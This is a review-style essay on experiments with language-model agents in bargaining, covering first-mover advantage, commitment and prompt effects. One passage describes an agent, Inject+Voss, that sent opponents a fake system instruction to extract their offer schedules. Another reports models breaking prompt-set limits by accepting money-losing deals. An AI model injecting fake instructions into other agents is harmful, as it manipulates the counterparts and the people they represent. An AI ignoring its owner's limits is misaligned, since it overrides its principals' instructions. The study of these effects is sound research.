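Some models gained by holding out longer. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, the buyer got 35.2% of the surplus. GPT-5.2 got 52.3% as the buyer when the roles were reversed. It took 0.43 rounds longer to agree as the seller. GPT-5.2 could have given way at any point, so it showed patience or persistence rather than commitment.

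The models reached a deal 98.9% of the time, but they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the benchmark.

AgoraBench gives mixed evidence on whether proposing first helps the buyer. Two of the three buyers paid less when they proposed first than when the seller opened at 520 dollars, but Gemini 1.5 Flash paid 9.60 dollars more. When the buyer goes first, its opening price also replaces the seller's as the anchor, so the test can't separate the effect of moving first from the effect of the opening price.

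### Near-even splits and costly refusals

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had 78 people in Osaka divide 100 points through alternating offers, ten times each. Some bargained with other people and some with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Player 1 made the first offer, player 2 could reply with a second, and player 1 could then make a third and last. Each round of delay multiplied player 1's points by 0.6 and player 2's by 0.4.

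Backward induction gives the following solution.

- In the third stage, player 1 can keep all 100 points. This is worth 60 to player 1 one stage earlier.
- In the second stage, player 2 therefore offers 60 and keeps 40. Those 40 points are worth 16 to player 2 in the first stage.
- Player 1 therefore opens by offering 16 and keeps 84.

Hardly anyone did this. People offered an average of 41.7 points to other people and 38.2 to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's offers varied even less, with exactly 40 points in 253 of its 260 openings. Player 1 still scored higher. Against GPT-5.4, people averaged 56.3 points as player 1 and 36.7 as player 2. Fu and colleagues call this a first-mover advantage, but player 1 also made the last offer and lost less by waiting, so the experiment can't show how much of the advantage came from moving first.

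GPT-5.4 also refused low offers when accepting would have earned it more. It turned down almost a fifth of offers below 50 points, then made counteroffers that gave the person 58 or 59 points on average. That left it about 42 points, which the delay reduced to about 17. In 40 of the 41 cases where it refused an opening offer, its counteroffer would have earned it less than accepting.

A self-interested player 2 would accept anything above 16, so GPT-5.4 behaved more like the people who reject low offers in the ultimatum game. Participants would have had good reason to offer the model more if they had known this. They had to guess how it would respond, and they offered it less than they offered each other.

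People accepted offers below 50 points about equally often from GPT-5.4 (86.0%) and from other people (85.3%). In a third version of the experiment, GPT-5.4's earnings could determine another participant's payment, and acceptance rose to 97.6%. People may therefore be less willing to punish an AI agent for a low offer when it bargains for somebody else, as most commercial agents do.

### How much depends on the prompt?

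In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude models buy and sell belongings for them without people approving individual deals. The company ran four copies of the market at once, and in two of them each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got 2.68 dollars more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid 2.45 dollars less than a Haiku buyer. These differences were substantial relative to the median price of 12 dollars.

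Instructions to bargain hard had much less effect. Sellers who gave them got about 6 dollars more per item, but they had also named asking prices about 26 dollars higher in interviews before the market opened. Once Anthropic adjusted for those asking prices, the instructions had no significant effect on price. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining didn't pay significantly less. The employees chose their own instructions, so this isn't a controlled test of firmness. Their counterparts also couldn't see the instructions, so the instructions couldn't work as commitments.

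Prompts mattered more in a competition that Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) describe in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. Entrants wrote prompts for agents, which then held 180,098 negotiations over prices, rental contracts and jobs. The researchers used GPT-4.5 to score each prompt for warmth and dominance. Agents with dominant prompts claimed more in the deals they made, but their negotiations ran longer and broke down more often. Agents with warm prompts earned less per deal in the contract negotiations, but did better overall because they reached more deals. These are correlations, and the warm prompts may also have been better in other ways.

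MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent that was instructed to use "ruthless tactics" and ignore fairness. It struggled to claim value because other agents routinely walked away from it. An opponent that cared only about its own payoff would accept any deal better than no deal, so either the agent offered its opponents too little or they were reacting to its manner.

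Another agent, Inject+Voss, sent its opponents a fake system instruction to list their offers, from the opening to the best and final one, and then used the answers against them. This works on agents that open high and hide a lower limit. An agent bound to a high minimum would benefit if its opponent knew that minimum.

The prompt's format can also affect the split. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, GPT-5-mini's share as a buyer against itself rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, while most other models' shares barely changed. Removing discount factors from the prompts made negotiations longer, but buyers still got the largest shares with Alibaba's models and the smallest with OpenAI's.

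A prompt can also limit which deals an agent may accept, but not every model keeps to the limit. Bergemann's prompts forbade agents to accept a loss, yet when no deal could benefit both sides, GPT-4.1 sellers sold to o3 buyers below their own limit in 11.5% of negotiations. In Liang and Xu's core experiment, which gave similar instructions, 36.2% of negotiations between copies of GPT-4o-mini ended in a contract that lost money for one side, while none did for the three leading models. A strong model may therefore keep reliably to a limit set in its prompt.

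### Has anyone tested commitment alone?

None of these experiments lets a language model bind itself to a minimum, so none can measure the value of doing so. The table shows what they vary instead.

| Experiment | Who proposes first | How firm each side is |
|---|---|---|
| Bergemann and colleagues | Always the seller | Differs between models and with training |
| Oh and colleagues (camera market) | Varied | Opening price varied |
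| Shah and colleagues | Not varied | Time pressure and alternatives varied |
| Liang and Xu | Varied | Announced patience varied |
| Fu and colleagues | Always the more patient player | Not varied |
| Anthropic | Left to the agents | Depends on owners' instructions |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Not tested | Depends on entrants' prompts |

One of Liang and Xu's additional experiments comes closest to testing commitment. An owner can give its agent a discount factor different from its own. If the other side learns this discount factor and believes it, the owner has in effect sent a delegate with different preferences, much like Schelling's bargaining agent with visible instructions. Rubinstein's formula implies that an owner should always announce a high discount factor.

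The results only partly supported this. When the owner's real discount factor was 0.9, all nine models did best on average as sellers if the prompt also gave 0.9, the highest value tested. As buyers, five did better with a lower number. When the real value was 0.7, seven did best as sellers if the prompt overstated it as 0.9. Even where a high number helped, it did not stop the agent from conceding. In an ordinary negotiation, the other side would have reason to doubt that number.

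An experiment that isolates commitment has to change only whether a party can go below its announced minimum, and keep the models, payoffs, order of offers and wording the same. Chlaß and Miettinen came close with people in Jena by changing whether the proposer could see the responder's binding minimum. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues compared trained agents with and without enforceable commitments, but the agents were not language models, and they were learning to cooperate rather than dividing a surplus. Liang and Xu suggest that automatic profit checks and limits on the number of rounds could serve as commitment devices, but leave this for future work.
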